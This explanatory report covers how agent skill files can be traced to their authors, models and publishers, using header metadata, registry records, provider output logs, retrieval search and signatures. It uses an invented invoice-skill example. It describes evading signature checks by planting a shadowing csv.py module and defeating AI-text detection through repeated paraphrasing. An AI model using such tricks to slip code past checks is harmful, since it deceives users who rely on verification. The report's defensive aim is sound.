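# Tracing agent skill files to the models and users that produced them

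## What a skill file is and what tracing it means

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and reference files that an AI agent loads to do a particular kind of task. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can read files, run commands and work through a job in several steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025, and agents from many other companies now use it. A skill might hold a team's rules for reviewing code, a method for filling in PDF forms, or a university's rates for research budgets.

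Skills are mostly plain text, so anyone who can open one can copy it, change a few lines and republish it, and nothing in the folder has to show where it came from. Tracing a skill means working out, from whatever evidence remains, who or what wrote it, what earlier material it was based on, and who has handled it since. This matters for security because an agent follows a skill with its user's permissions, as Seddik (2026) points out in *Skill Constellations*, so a skill can run commands, reach the network and modify files. It also matters because some skills are sold. *SkillCODER* (2026), a paper on marking commercial skills, cites subscription prices from $50 to over $5,000 a month for individual agent capabilities.

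### The folder and how an agent loads it

The only file a skill must have is SKILL.md. It has a short header in YAML, a simple notation for labelled values, followed by a body of instructions in Markdown, which is text with light formatting marks. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official definition of the format, requires two header fields: a name of at most 64 characters, which must match the folder's name, and a description of at most 1,024 characters, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The body can take any form. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates or images.

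An invented example, a skill for checking invoices that an accountant called Ana has published, might read:

```
---
name: invoice-check
description: Checks supplier invoices against purchase
  orders. Use when an invoice arrives for payment.
metadata:
  author: ana
---
1. Find the purchase order with the same number.
2. Run scripts/totals.py to add up the lines.
3. Flag any difference above 2 percent.
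4. Hold the invoice if its number has appeared before.
5. For tax rates, read references/tax.md.
```

The author line is optional, and so is the metadata block that contains it. The block is a list of labels and values, and whoever saves the file can type anything there. When the specification appeared, the developer Simon Willison (2025) singled out this field in *Agent Skills*, calling the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". Few authors include the block. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, found one in 13% of the skills they collected from a public registry and in 10% of those from ordinary software projects.

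An agent reads a skill in stages. At start-up it loads only the name and description of each installed skill, which take up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a request seems to fit a description, the model reads the full SKILL.md. It opens the other files only if the task requires them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives an example involving a PDF form. Claude runs a command to read the PDF skill's SKILL.md, follows a pointer to a second file about forms, and then proceeds with the user's request. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts the form's fields, and Claude can run the script without reading its code.

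Destefanis (2026) explains in *Authoring Agent Skills* that the choice of skill on this automatic path is probabilistic, whereas a user who calls a skill by name is certain to get it. Because skills load in stages, a clue in a script or reference file may never enter the model's context, so an investigator who can watch the agent work but cannot open the folder may miss it.

Researchers also use the word "skill" more broadly. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) counts six senses, among them code functions, SKILL.md packages, and adapters (small sets of extra weights trained for a model). *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R), a definition meant to fit any representation. C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy that turns observations and past steps into actions, T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface through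 which an agent or program calls the skill. In Ana's file, the description states most of C, and the numbered steps and the script make up π. The notation is heavier than a folder of text needs, but it is useful for tracing because it separates the procedure, π, from its wording, and someone who copies the file can replace every sentence while keeping the procedure intact.

### From product feature to shared standard

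Anthropic launched skills as a feature of the Claude apps, its coding agent Claude Code and its developer platform. Within weeks, developers had published thousands of skills on GitHub and written loaders for competing agents. On 18 December 2025, Anthropic published the format as an open standard. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (GW OSPO, 2026), an essay from George Washington University's open-source office, noted in August 2026 that anyone could implement the standard but Anthropic remained its steward, with no technical charter or release schedule.

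On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) announced the transfer of the standard, with its name, logo, GitHub organisation and web domain, to a foundation that Anthropic had co-founded with Block and OpenAI under the Linux Foundation. By then, more than 70 agent platforms had adopted the format, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. For the next stage, Anthropic proposed versioned releases, a formal process for proposals, and security guidance for people who write and install skills, but it listed no mechanism for recording authorship.

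Anthropic also counted 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. According to Jones in *Agent Skills*, the foundation's announcement, the first figure refers to listings on one registry, skills.sh. A registry is a catalogue where people publish and install skills. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, the front page of skills.sh, gives a single command that installs a skill from the name of a GitHub owner and repository. The files are stored on GitHub. Gao and colleagues tried to fetch the 19,830 skills there that had at least 20 installs in March 2026 and retrieved 18,463. The repositories behind the others had disappeared or gone private, so a skill can remain listed after the evidence of where it came from is no longer available.

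*SkillTrace* (2026), a paper on auditing reuse, describes other channels, including the public directories ClawHub and SkillHub and the marketplace Agensi, where people buy and sell skill packages. Companies also run private catalogues. Block's engineers share hundreds of skills internally. At Brainlabs, Jones writes, employees submit skills through the note-taking service Notion, and a human reviews them before they reach anyone's agent. Many skills pass through no registry because developers copy the folder from one repository to another. About half of the SKILL.md files on GitHub are exact copies of another file.

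### People, models and agents as writers

Specialists write some skills themselves. Duncan Brown, Syracuse University's vice president for research, wrote one that builds grant budgets from the university's rates and its sponsors' rules. Models write other skills at a user's request, and Anthropic supplies a skill for this called skill-creator. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Agent Skills* (2025), Claude asks about the user's workflow, generates the folder, formats SKILL.md and bundles the supporting files, so the user doesn't have to edit anything by hand. Anthropic also advises users who have finished a task with Claude to have it write a skill recording what worked and what went wrong.

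Agents can also write skills from their own experience, without a person requesting each one. Li surveys 124 papers, 103 of them from 2026, largely about systems that do this. The agent gathers evidence from its runs, proposes a new or revised skill, checks it, and stores it in a library for later agents to read. One such system, SkillClaw, revises shared skills using the interactions of many users, so the resulting text doesn't come from any single user.

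No one knows how many public skills were made in each of these ways. In *GitSkills*, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) collected 3.8 million SKILL.md files from GitHub, and they list how many of them agents create or maintain as an open question. The answer has some practical importance. Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, an early 2026 benchmark in which curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that agents generated for themselves lowered them by 1.3.

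Many real skills also come from several sources. The GW OSPO essay describes one for reviewing scientific prose. The expertise came from thirty video lectures by Kristin Sainani, which the essay's author distilled into a skill using a chain of several AI tools. More than a hundred people made their own copies on GitHub, and Brown turned one of those copies into a version for physicists, with a file called HISTORY.md that records what changed. Brown's record-keeping is admirable and, judging by the metadata figures, unusual. Without that file, there would be at least three defensible answers to who wrote the skill, and none would be easy to find.

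### Four questions about origin

Ana's invoice skill began when Ana asked a model, M, for a skill that checks supplier invoices. M drafted the folder under Ana's account with M's provider. Ana tightened the tolerance from 5 percent to 2 percent, added the step about repeated invoice numbers, and published the result. Ben downloaded it, changed the author line to his own name, and republished it. Chloe found Ben's version, had a different model, N, rewrite every sentence but keep the procedure, and published the new version.

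"Where did this come from?" now has several correct answers for each version:

| Version | Account that published it | Model that drafted most of the wording | Earlier skill it derives from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | Ana's | M | None |
| Ben's | Ben's | M | Ana's |
| Chloe's | Chloe's | N | Ben's, and through it Ana's |

Registry records can show which account published a skill. For Chloe's version, that is Chloe's account, though she wrote none of it. Evidence from the wording, if it works, leads to N, which did not devise the procedure. Only a comparison with older skills leads back to Ana. *SkillTrace* addresses this last problem by testing whether a skill preserves traces of an earlier one, even when the two packages look dissimilar overall.

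The remaining question, whose copy leaked, arises when a skill was supposed to stay with a limited group. Suppose Ana instead sells the skill to fifty buyers, including Ben and Chloe, and the file turns up on a public site. Nobody doubts that the file is Ana's, but Ana wants to know which buyer's copy leaked and cannot tell if all the copies are identical. Ana cannot lock the file because, as *SkillCODER* observes, licensed copies have to remain usable, readable and editable. Even if Ana traces the leak to Ben's copy, that does not show who leaked it, since Ben could have posted it or someone could have broken into Ben's laptop.

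Confusing these questions produces wrong answers. Seddik used dated file histories to reconstruct who had copied from whom across 2.2 million adoptions of skills on GitHub, and checked the method on 1,534 folders where an installation tool had recorded the actual source. The recorded source had held the skill earlier in 99.1% of cases, but the method identified it as the source in only 26.7%, because it credits the earlier holder of the most skills in a batch, which is usually a large catalogue. Seddik therefore treats the results as a measure of "distribution rather than authorship". Ignoring dates makes the errors worse. Of the 20 repositories that looked like the biggest suppliers in an undated snapshot, only 7 stayed in the top 20 once Seddik credited each repository only for skills it had held first. The other 13 were late adopters, like Ben.

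### Integrity, authenticity and authorship

Three properties of a file often travel under the single word "verified", and they need separate proofs.

Integrity means that the file has not changed since some reference point. The standard check is a digest, a short value computed from a file's exact bytes, which changes if any byte changes. When Ben replaces "ana" with "ben", the digest of SKILL.md no longer matches Ana's, although every instruction is the same. If Ben had left the line alone, the digests would match but would not show which copy came first. Destefanis and colleagues group identical files by digest and keep one full record for each group, but they do not assume that this copy is the original. They also caution that two folders with an identical SKILL.md may hold different scripts, so an integrity check on Ana's skill has to cover totals.py as well as the instructions.

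Authenticity means that the holder of a particular cryptographic key approved the file. The evidence is a signature, a value that only the key's holder can produce for a given digest and that anyone can check. If Ben signs the republished version with his own key, the signature will verify, but it will prove only that the holder of Ben's key approved those bytes.

Authorship concerns who composed the content, and neither of the other properties implies it. Ben's signed version can reach every user unaltered and with a valid signature, even though Ben composed only one word of it. Authorship also comes in degrees. M drafted most of the sentences in Ana's version, but Ana contributed the 2 percent rule and the check for repeated numbers. The rule and the check remain in Chloe's version, although neither Ana nor M wrote any of its sentences. A record that M produced the draft "under Ana's account"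 does not show that Ana was using the account, because somebody else may have been logged in.

### How often a test is wrong

A digest either matches or it doesn't, but most other evidence about origin is a score, such as the strength of a watermark or the similarity of two texts. Somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive, and any threshold produces both false positives and false negatives.

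Suppose Ana has a test for skills that derive from her invoice skill, and tries it on 20 skills known to be derived and 1,000 known to be unrelated. The test flags 18 of the 20, so its true-positive rate, also called recall, is 90%. It flags 10 of the 1,000, so its false-positive rate is 1%. Ana then runs it across a registry of a million skills, of which 20 are derived. It finds about 18 of them and wrongly flags about 10,000 others. The chance that a flagged skill derives from Ana's is therefore about 18 in 10,018, or less than 0.2%.

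A test's precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and it depends on how common the thing sought is among the items tested. Seddik reports a precision of 98.3% and a recall of 80.9% for a filter that flags risky capabilities in skills. Nearly every skill it flagged had such a capability, and it missed about a fifth of the skills that had one. Ana's test would have a similarly high precision if she applied it to 200 skills already under suspicion, half of them truly derived. It would flag 90 correctly and 1 wrongly, a precision of 99%.

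To search the whole registry with the same confidence, Ana would need a false-positive rate of about one in five million. A trial on 1,000 unrelated skills is too small to establish a rate that low. Even if the test flagged none of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 false accusations across the registry.

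## Authorship records in the file, the registry and the model provider's logs

The most direct evidence of a skill's origin is a record someone made when writing or publishing it. These records are in the skill's folder and its code history, in the registry, and in the logs of the company whose model drafted the text. They differ mainly in who can alter them. Anyone with a copy of the folder can edit its contents, but the registry's operator controls the registry's records, and only the model provider can search its own logs.

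### The header

The Agent Skills specification defines six header fields: name, description, licence, compatibility, pre-approved tools and a metadata block. It has no field for an author, a version or a model, and "author" and "version" appear only as sample labels for the metadata block.

The format therefore has room for a full account of a skill's origin, if the publisher wants to give one. A scrupulous Ben could have republished Ana's skill with this header:

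```
---
name: invoice-check
description: Checks supplier invoices against purchase
  orders. Use when an invoice arrives for payment.
metadata:
  author: ben
  version: "1.1"
  based-on: ana/invoice-check
  drafted-with: model-m
---
```

A program couldn't rely on finding these lines, because the last two labels are made up and another publisher might choose "source" and "model" instead. Even the placement of the version number varies. OpenClaw's *Skill format*, from the open-source agent project that runs the ClawHub registry, puts it in the main part of the header rather than in the metadata block. The specification's reference validator doesn't check the author's name, only whether a header is well formed and follows the naming rules.

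An author's name typed into a skill file can seem more trustworthy once it appears in a registry. Google Cloud's *Frontmatter* describes a registry record that Google's software fills from the header of SKILL.md, including any author in the metadata block. A user who sees the name there might assume that Google checked it.

The author's name can also be removed for compatibility. snapsynapse's *Skill Provenance*, the documentation of an open-source tool for tracking versions of skills, lists OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Perplexity Computer as accepting only a skill's name and description, so the tool's packaging script makes a separate copy for them without the metadata block. A missing author line is therefore weak evidence that somebody removed it to hide something.

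### Manifests and change logs

Skill Provenance keeps a fuller history inside the folder. It adds a manifest listing each file's role, version and digest, and a change log explaining what changed and why. The tool is itself a skill. When a work session starts, the agent checks the files against the manifest. At the end, the agent updates the versions, recomputes the digests and adds a change log entry. A small script can run the same check without an agent and report whether every file matches, some file differs, or the folder has no manifest.

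If Ana had used this tool, her customers could have caught a corrupted download or a colleague's accidental edit, but not Ben's change, because he could have run the tool again after editing the author line to create a new digest. snapsynapse acknowledges that the manifest is unsigned, that anyone can change a file and its digest together, and that users should "verify the source too".

Change logs work well when people want to keep them, as Brown did with the physics version of the writing skill, but they can still lose early entries. The change log in Skill Provenance's own package holds only the last five entries, while the full history stays in the project's repository. If other projects do the same, a much-revised skill may reach its users without the entry that named its first author.

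Some maintainers record where a skill came from. AI skill mcp, a Chinese-language collection on GitHub, puts a SOURCE.md file in each skill's repository with the time of the last sync and, if somebody else wrote the skill, a link to the original. For privacy, the maintainers also remove a file containing ClawHub's internal ID for the owner before each upload. A reader of the repository can therefore trace a skill to its source but can't use that ID to find the owner's registry account.

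### AI authorship in code history

Many skills live in Git repositories. Git saves each set of changes as a commit with a name, an email address and a message, all of which the user can set. Some coding agents add a credit such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the message. The credit applies to the whole commit, so it doesn't show which lines the model wrote, and the user can delete it. The command git blame shows which commit last changed a line, but Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that it doesn't show whether a human, an AI or both made the change.

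*Agent Trace* (2026), a proposal from the company behind the Cursor code editor, would record authorship line by line. Each record has an identifier, a time and a list of files. Each file's entry lists the conversations that contributed to it and the ranges of lines that each one produced. The entry for a range can include the type of contributor (human, AI, mixed or unknown), the model's name, and a digest of the lines so that software can recognise them after they move. The record can also link to the conversation.

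The five steps in Ana's SKILL.md occupy lines 8 to 12, and a careful record would divide them like this:

| Lines | Content | Contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | Find the purchase order; run the script | AI, model M |
| 10 | Flag differences above 2 percent | Mixed: M's sentence, Ana's number |
| 11 | Hold repeated invoice numbers | Human |
| 12 | Read the tax rates | AI, model M |

To find out who wrote line 11, a program would use git blame to identify the commit that last changed it, look up that commit's record, and find the range containing the line. The fields in the skill's header are much less detailed.

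Much of the detail is optional, though. A valid record can mark lines 1 to 50 as AI-written without identifying the model or the conversation. Cursor doesn't specify where tools should store the records or how they should handle rebases and merges, which rewrite or combine histories. Anyone who copies only the skill's folder won't get the records unless the publisher stores them there.

Cursor published the proposal as version 0.1.0, a request for comments. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) names Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the proposal's supporters, and in April 2026 Thoughtworks saw "early interest" from development teams. Developers can already get something similar from agentdiff, which connects to the major coding agents, saves the agent, the model, an excerpt of the prompt and the line ranges with each commit, and signs the result. Both the proposal and agentdiff depend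 on the writer installing the software, which someone who wants to hide a model's involvement won't do.

### Registry accounts, dates and badges

A hosted registry's records are better evidence than anything in the folder because a publisher can't rewrite them at will. But many registries aren't hosted and are just curated lists of GitHub repositories, as Nesbitt (2026) observes in *Skills registry threat models*.

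ClawHub hosts its skills and documents in detail what it records. Publishers sign in and upload with a token, a secret value that stands in for a password. OpenClaw's *Publishing* describes how ClawHub checks that the token has permission to publish for the chosen owner and then scans the files for security problems. According to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, anyone can look up the owner's handle, the files in each version, and when each version appeared. ClawHub can also match a local copy's digest to a published version. The user must also supply the skill's name, so Ana could not use this to discover that Ben had republished her files under another name.

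These records are good evidence of which account uploaded a file, what the file contained and when it was uploaded. Security researchers use them to find more malicious skills once they have found one. Without needing either publisher's real name, Unit 42, the threat-research team at Palo Alto Networks, linked a group of skills that stole cryptocurrency keys to a single publisher account and found another account that had put identical malicious code into most of its skills.

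The link between a skill and an account can change. Owners can transfer a skill to another user, rename it, or merge it into another listing. When an owner deletes a skill, ClawHub reserves the name for 30 days and then lets another publisher claim it. Account handles can change too, so staff who restore a lost account compare GitHub's permanent account numbers. An investigator therefore needs to know who owned the skill on the date of the version in question, who may differ from the owner named on today's listing.

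ClawHub's public skill record has no field for an earlier skill by another publisher. Its "provenance" field covers the GitHub source of an upload. The field identifies a GitHub import only if ClawHub itself found and stored the repository and commit, and otherwise reads "unavailable". The web importer accepts only public repositories that belong to the signed-in account, and it rejects forks, which are copies that GitHub links to their originals. This prevents someone from forking another publisher's repository and importing the fork, but Ben could still put Ana's files in a new repository of his own and import that. ClawHub would then correctly record Ben's repository as the GitHub source.

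When a user installs a skill, ClawHub's command-line tool writes installation metadata to a hidden file called origin.json. Publishing leaves out hidden files, so this record stays on Ben's computer when he republishes the folder, and readers have to rely on what the publisher chooses to disclose. One real ClawHub listing, *Clawdhub Copy*, explains how to use the registry's command-line tool. The only hint of copying in its header is the word "Copy" in the title, which the publisher chose.

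ClawHub has little reason to track copying because it publishes every skill under MIT-0, a licence that lets anyone redistribute the text without crediting its author. If Ana published there, Ben didn't violate the licence by removing her name.

The catalogues skills.sh and SkillsMP point to files on GitHub. A SkillsMP page such as *ClawHub CLI* shows the name, description and metadata from the file's header. It is unclear whether either site keeps its own record of lineage. An investigator can check the GitHub repository, which shows its parent if it is a fork but not if someone uploaded the same files afresh.

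ClawHub's "verify" command gives a positive result if the chosen version of a skill has a generated information card, has passed the security scan and has not been blocked as malware by a moderator. None of these conditions concerns authorship. ClawHub's administrators can separately mark a publisher as trusted, and the registry bars publishers from using "verified", "official" or "trusted" as topic labels on their own listings. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* describes how staff can review public evidence of who owns a name in the real world when two parties dispute it. A trusted mark or a successful claim is thus some evidence of who runs an account, but no evidence that the account's owner wrote a particular skill.

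### Searching a provider's stored outputs

The company that runs model M may have evidence that nobody else has, because its servers handled Ana's request for a draft and M's answer under her account. If the company kept the text, it could compare a published skill with everything M had written.

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed this kind of search to catch people who disguise machine-written text by having a second model reword it. The provider converts every output yᵢ into a list of numbers, f(yᵢ), that represents its meaning. Given a suspect text y′, it calculates

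score(y′) = maxᵢ cos(f(y′), f(yᵢ)),

where cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The score is therefore the similarity between the suspect text and the closest stored output. An exact copy scores 1, and the provider counts any score above a chosen threshold as a match. The researchers also tried BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, in which rare words count for more.

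The test used databases of up to 15 million machine-written passages, 2,000 of which were paraphrased with DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing. The match threshold was set so that 1% of human-written passages would match by mistake. The search found 97.3% of the paraphrases when the passages imitated Project Gutenberg books and 80.4% when they imitated Wikipedia. Enlarging the database from 1 million to 15 million passages lowered the detection rate by 1 percentage point for the books and 9.6 for Wikipedia. The search found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when the texts were only 20 tokens long, and it needed about 50 tokens to work well. A whole SKILL.md is normally longer than 50 tokens, but a single borrowed step may not be.

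BM25 did better than comparing meanings. In one test with outputs from three models, it found 95.2% of one model's most heavily paraphrased passages, while comparing meanings found 75.4%. DIPPER's rewrites evidently kept enough of the original words to be recognisable. This result is less encouraging for skills, because unrelated invoice skills also share words such as "supplier" and "purchase order".

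These rates also measure an easier task than finding an account. The test counts any stored output above the threshold as a match, which is enough to conclude that M probably wrote the text. To trace it to Ana's account, the provider must also pick the right output, and M may have drafted hundreds of similar invoice skills for other customers. Krishna and colleagues call a 1% false-positive rate "likely too high in practice". As in Ana's search of the whole registry, mistaken matches could far outnumber correct ones, and each would point to a customer who had nothing to do with the skill.

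Later work found weaknesses in the search. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) reports that it works after one round of paraphrasing, but that accuracy falls to nearly 50% after five rounds if the attacker keeps the most evasive version. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, reasonably questions such results, because the repeated rewriting may have changed the meaning so much that a match would no longer be appropriate. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) tested the search on machine-written passages pasted into longer human texts. The search performed badly when only 10% of the text came from the model, because the human text lowered the overall similarity. A skill with two paragraphs by M inside a long company manual would pose the same problem. All these experiments used ordinary prose,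 and nobody seems to have repeated them on skill files.

A match can also point to the wrong person. Suppose Ben pastes Ana's skill into M and asks for a spelling check. M returns the whole file, so Ben's account contains an output almost identical to Ana's. The dates could show that Ana's came first, but only if the provider still had her earlier session.

### What a provider cannot search

Only the provider can run the search, so Ana would need its cooperation, and perhaps a court order. The provider can search only what it has kept. If it deletes outputs after 30 days, for example, and Ben's copy appears three months after Ana's session, it has nothing left to compare the copy with. Some business customers have contracts under which the provider stores neither prompts nor outputs. The provider could keep digests instead of text, which would take little space and reveal less, but it could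 then find only exact copies.

Model providers could probably store every output, but doing so raises privacy problems. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's outputs would need only 5 terabytes of storage a month at 2023 volumes. They worried more that a public search tool would indirectly expose every customer's answers. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, also lets companies keep personal data only as long as their stated purpose requires, so a provider would have to justify holding years of conversations in case somebody later wanted to trace a skill.

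Logs that do exist may be hard to compare. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for holding AI applications to account, describes recording the model version, prompt and settings behind each output as an emerging practice without a standard format. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed receipts for individual answers, which customers could keep as their own evidence.

People can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, which leaves no log with any provider. If Chloe rewrote Ben's version with one on a laptop, only Chloe would have a record of the session.

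### How Anthropic traced 24,000 accounts

False and shared accounts also make users harder to trace, though a provider can sometimes overcome this obstacle. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it wrote that the companies had bought access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

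Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and coordinated their timing, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

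This is strong evidence that an account opened under a false name can still be traced. However, it comes from one company's report on its own investigation, without the underlying logs. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that none of the three accused companies had responded when it was published.

Tracing a skill would also be harder in two ways. Anthropic started with suspicious accounts and looked for the organisation behind them, whereas Ana would start with a published text and need the provider to find the account that produced it. The campaigns also repeated similar prompts tens of thousands of times, while a single request for an invoice skill leaves no such pattern. After the investigation, Anthropic tightened its identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had most often used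 to set up false accounts. Stricter checks make an account better evidence of a person's identity, but they don't prevent someone else from using it with a borrowed password.

### The records after Ben's copy and Chloe's rewrite

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe all published on ClawHub, that Ana kept an Agent Trace record in her own repository, and that the providers of M and N both stored their customers' prompts and outputs. An investigator with access to everything would find the following:

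| Record | For Ben's version | For Chloe's version |
|---|---|---|
| Author line | Ben's name | Any name Chloe typed |
| Ana's Agent Trace record | Digests of all five steps still match | No digest matches |
| ClawHub | Ben's account, with a later date than Ana's | Chloe's account, with the latest date |
| M's logs | A near-exact match to Ana's session | A possible match to Ana's session, if enough wording survives |
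| N's logs | No session that produced it | Chloe's session, including the text she gave N to rewrite |

The last entry is the most informative. To get a rewrite, Chloe had to give N the text of Ben's version, so N's provider would hold the source and the result together. They would show directly that Chloe's version came from Ben's, however much N had changed the wording. But an investigator may not know which provider to ask, because nothing in Chloe's folder has to mention N.

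Ana's most practical evidence may be her own conversation with M. It contains the first draft, including the 5 percent tolerance, which Ben never saw because she changed it before publishing. Anyone can fake a transcript, so she would need M's provider to confirm it. This is a much smaller request than asking the provider to search every customer's outputs, because it would only have to look up one conversation in Ana's account, with her consent.

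## Digital signatures on skill packages

A list of digests alone doesn't protect Ana's skill from Ben, who can edit the files and then update the list to match. If Ana signs the list with her private key, Ben can still change the files and the list, but he can't produce her signature for the new list. Anyone can check the signature with her public key.

The Agent Skills format has no field for a digest or a signature, as the developer Pico points out in *Agent Skills Has No Integrity Layer. We Built One*. Publishers who want to sign their skills have to add their own signing method. NVIDIA does this for the skills agents use to work with its software.

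### How NVIDIA signs a folder

NVIDIA uses OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format that the Open Source Security Foundation released in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it as a way to sign an AI model's weights, settings and other files as one unit. A skill is also a set of files that belong together, so the same format works for it. Applied to Ana's invoice skill, it would involve five steps:

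1. The signing program computes a digest of every file in the folder.
2. It lists each file's path and digest in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with Ana's private key.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, skill.oms.sig, at the top level of the folder. Engineers call this a detached signature, because the other files stay as they were.
5. A user's program checks the signature, recomputes the digests and compares them with the manifest.

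The manifest for Ana's folder might contain these lines, with the digests shortened:

```
SKILL.md             sha256 4be1...
scripts/totals.py    sha256 90c7...
references/tax.md    sha256 d25a...
```

In symbols, if file i has path pᵢ and contents fᵢ, and H is the function that computes digests, the manifest is

m = [(p₁, H(f₁)), …, (pₙ, H(fₙ))],

and the signature is s = Sign(private key, m). The check succeeds only if s is valid for m under Ana's public key and every file the user received has the digest listed for its path. A strict check also requires that the folder contain no other files. The manifest leaves out skill.oms.sig itself, since a file can't contain its own digest.

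The documentation of the signing software, *model-signing 1.1.1*, describes the manifest as part of a statement that can also include other claims. An envelope holds the statement and its signature. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that a bundle encloses the envelope so that a user needs only one extra file.

To check one of NVIDIA's skills, a user needs the skill's folder, its signature file (skill.oms.sig) and NVIDIA's root certificate. A certificate is a file that ties a public key to a name, and the root certificate is the one the user decides to trust from the start. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* directs users to download the root certificate from the GitHub repository that holds the skills. An intruder who took over that repository could replace the skills, signatures and certificate together, and the check would then succeed for new users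 but fail for anyone using a copy of the real certificate saved earlier.

A second weakness, which is easier to avoid, is that the check can be set to ignore unsigned files. NVIDIA's instructions recommend the strict check for production use, but the example commands in its announcement include the option to ignore unsigned files. That option can let added code go undetected. When Python runs totals.py, it looks first in the script's own folder for the modules the script needs. If totals.py uses Python's standard csv module and someone adds a file called csv.py beside it, Python runs the added file instead. The lenient check still succeeds because every file that Ana signed is unchanged.

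### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

With an ordinary key pair, Ana has to keep her private key secret for as long as she publishes skills, and her users need a reliable way to learn her public key. This worked poorly on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, which used to accept signatures made with PGP, an older system of long-lived personal keys. When PyPI's staff reviewed those signatures, they found many that neither the registry nor its users could verify (PyPI, 2024).

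Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login. Ana signs in with an account such as Google or GitHub. Her computer creates a new key pair, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties the public key to her email address. Her computer signs the manifest and discards the private key. Sigstore then adds an entry to a public log in which changes to past entries can be detected. After the certificate expires, the log entry still shows that Ana signed while it was valid. Engineers call this keyless signing because, as the Sigstore project notes, maintainers have no keys to manage.

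In software projects, an automated workflow usually signs packages, so the certificate identifies a workflow instead of a person. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) gives the example "release.yml @ github.com/example/example", a workflow file and its repository. Identifying the workflow can help investigators after an attack. When someone compromised the Python project Ultralytics, responders could audit the malicious activity because the project used attestations and published through an automated workflow (Martin-Jones, *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*).

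Users still have to know which signer to expect. For OMS's keyless check, they must supply the signer's identity and the login service. If they enter Ben's address for Ben's copy, the check succeeds. Users could instead compare each release's signer with the previous one's, but *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that this produces many false alarms. A rule that raised an alert whenever the full signing identity changed did so for 75.8% of packages with at least two keyless-signed releases, largely because the certificates include the name of a code branch or version tag.

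A thief who takes over Ana's login can sign as her, but one who steals only her publishing token may have to upload without a signature, which some tools treat as a warning. The package manager pnpm can be set to refuse a release that has weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro tested this rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks with stolen credentials. It flagged 17, but the attackers could have got 15 of those through by adding evidence with the access they already had. The rule also blocked legitimate releases. Of the 1,000 most popular packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, 16 failed to install, 14 of them because a maintainer had published one security fix by hand. A missing signature is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it is weak evidence of theft.

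### What the signer approved

A valid signature on one of NVIDIA's skills proves that the holder of NVIDIA's signing key approved exactly these files. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes the review that comes before signing. Staff scan the skill for dangerous behaviour, compare it with the existing catalogue, and test agents with and without it. They then complete a skill card, which covers the skill's owner, licence and risks, and finally sign the folder. A skill that passed this review by mistake would still have a valid signature, and NVIDIA says that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe."

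The signature also doesn't identify who wrote the skill. It leads back to NVIDIA, but an employee, a contractor or a model could have written the text. The skill card is more useful because, according to NVIDIA, it explains who built the skill. Staff complete the card before signing, so the signature covers it. The name on the card is still only a claim, but NVIDIA can't easily deny having approved it. If the card also named the model that drafted the skill, NVIDIA would be vouching for that too.

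### One changed byte

Pico signed a real skill for handling email, added one byte to its README and ran the check again. The signature was still valid, because the signed statement hadn't changed. But the folder's digest no longer matched the one in the statement, so the program rejected the skill as modified.

Pico's scheme combines all the files into a single digest, so a failed check doesn't show which file changed. OMS lists the files separately, which makes a failed check much more useful for tracing. If Ben changes only the author line, SKILL.md no longer matches Ana's manifest, but totals.py and tax.md still do, so those two files are byte-for-byte the ones Ana signed. If totals.py is more than a few lines long, coincidence can't plausibly explain the match. The script would still match after Chloe's rewrite if she had N reword the instructions and left the script alone. A match on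 a standard licence text, by contrast, would show very little about where the folder came from.

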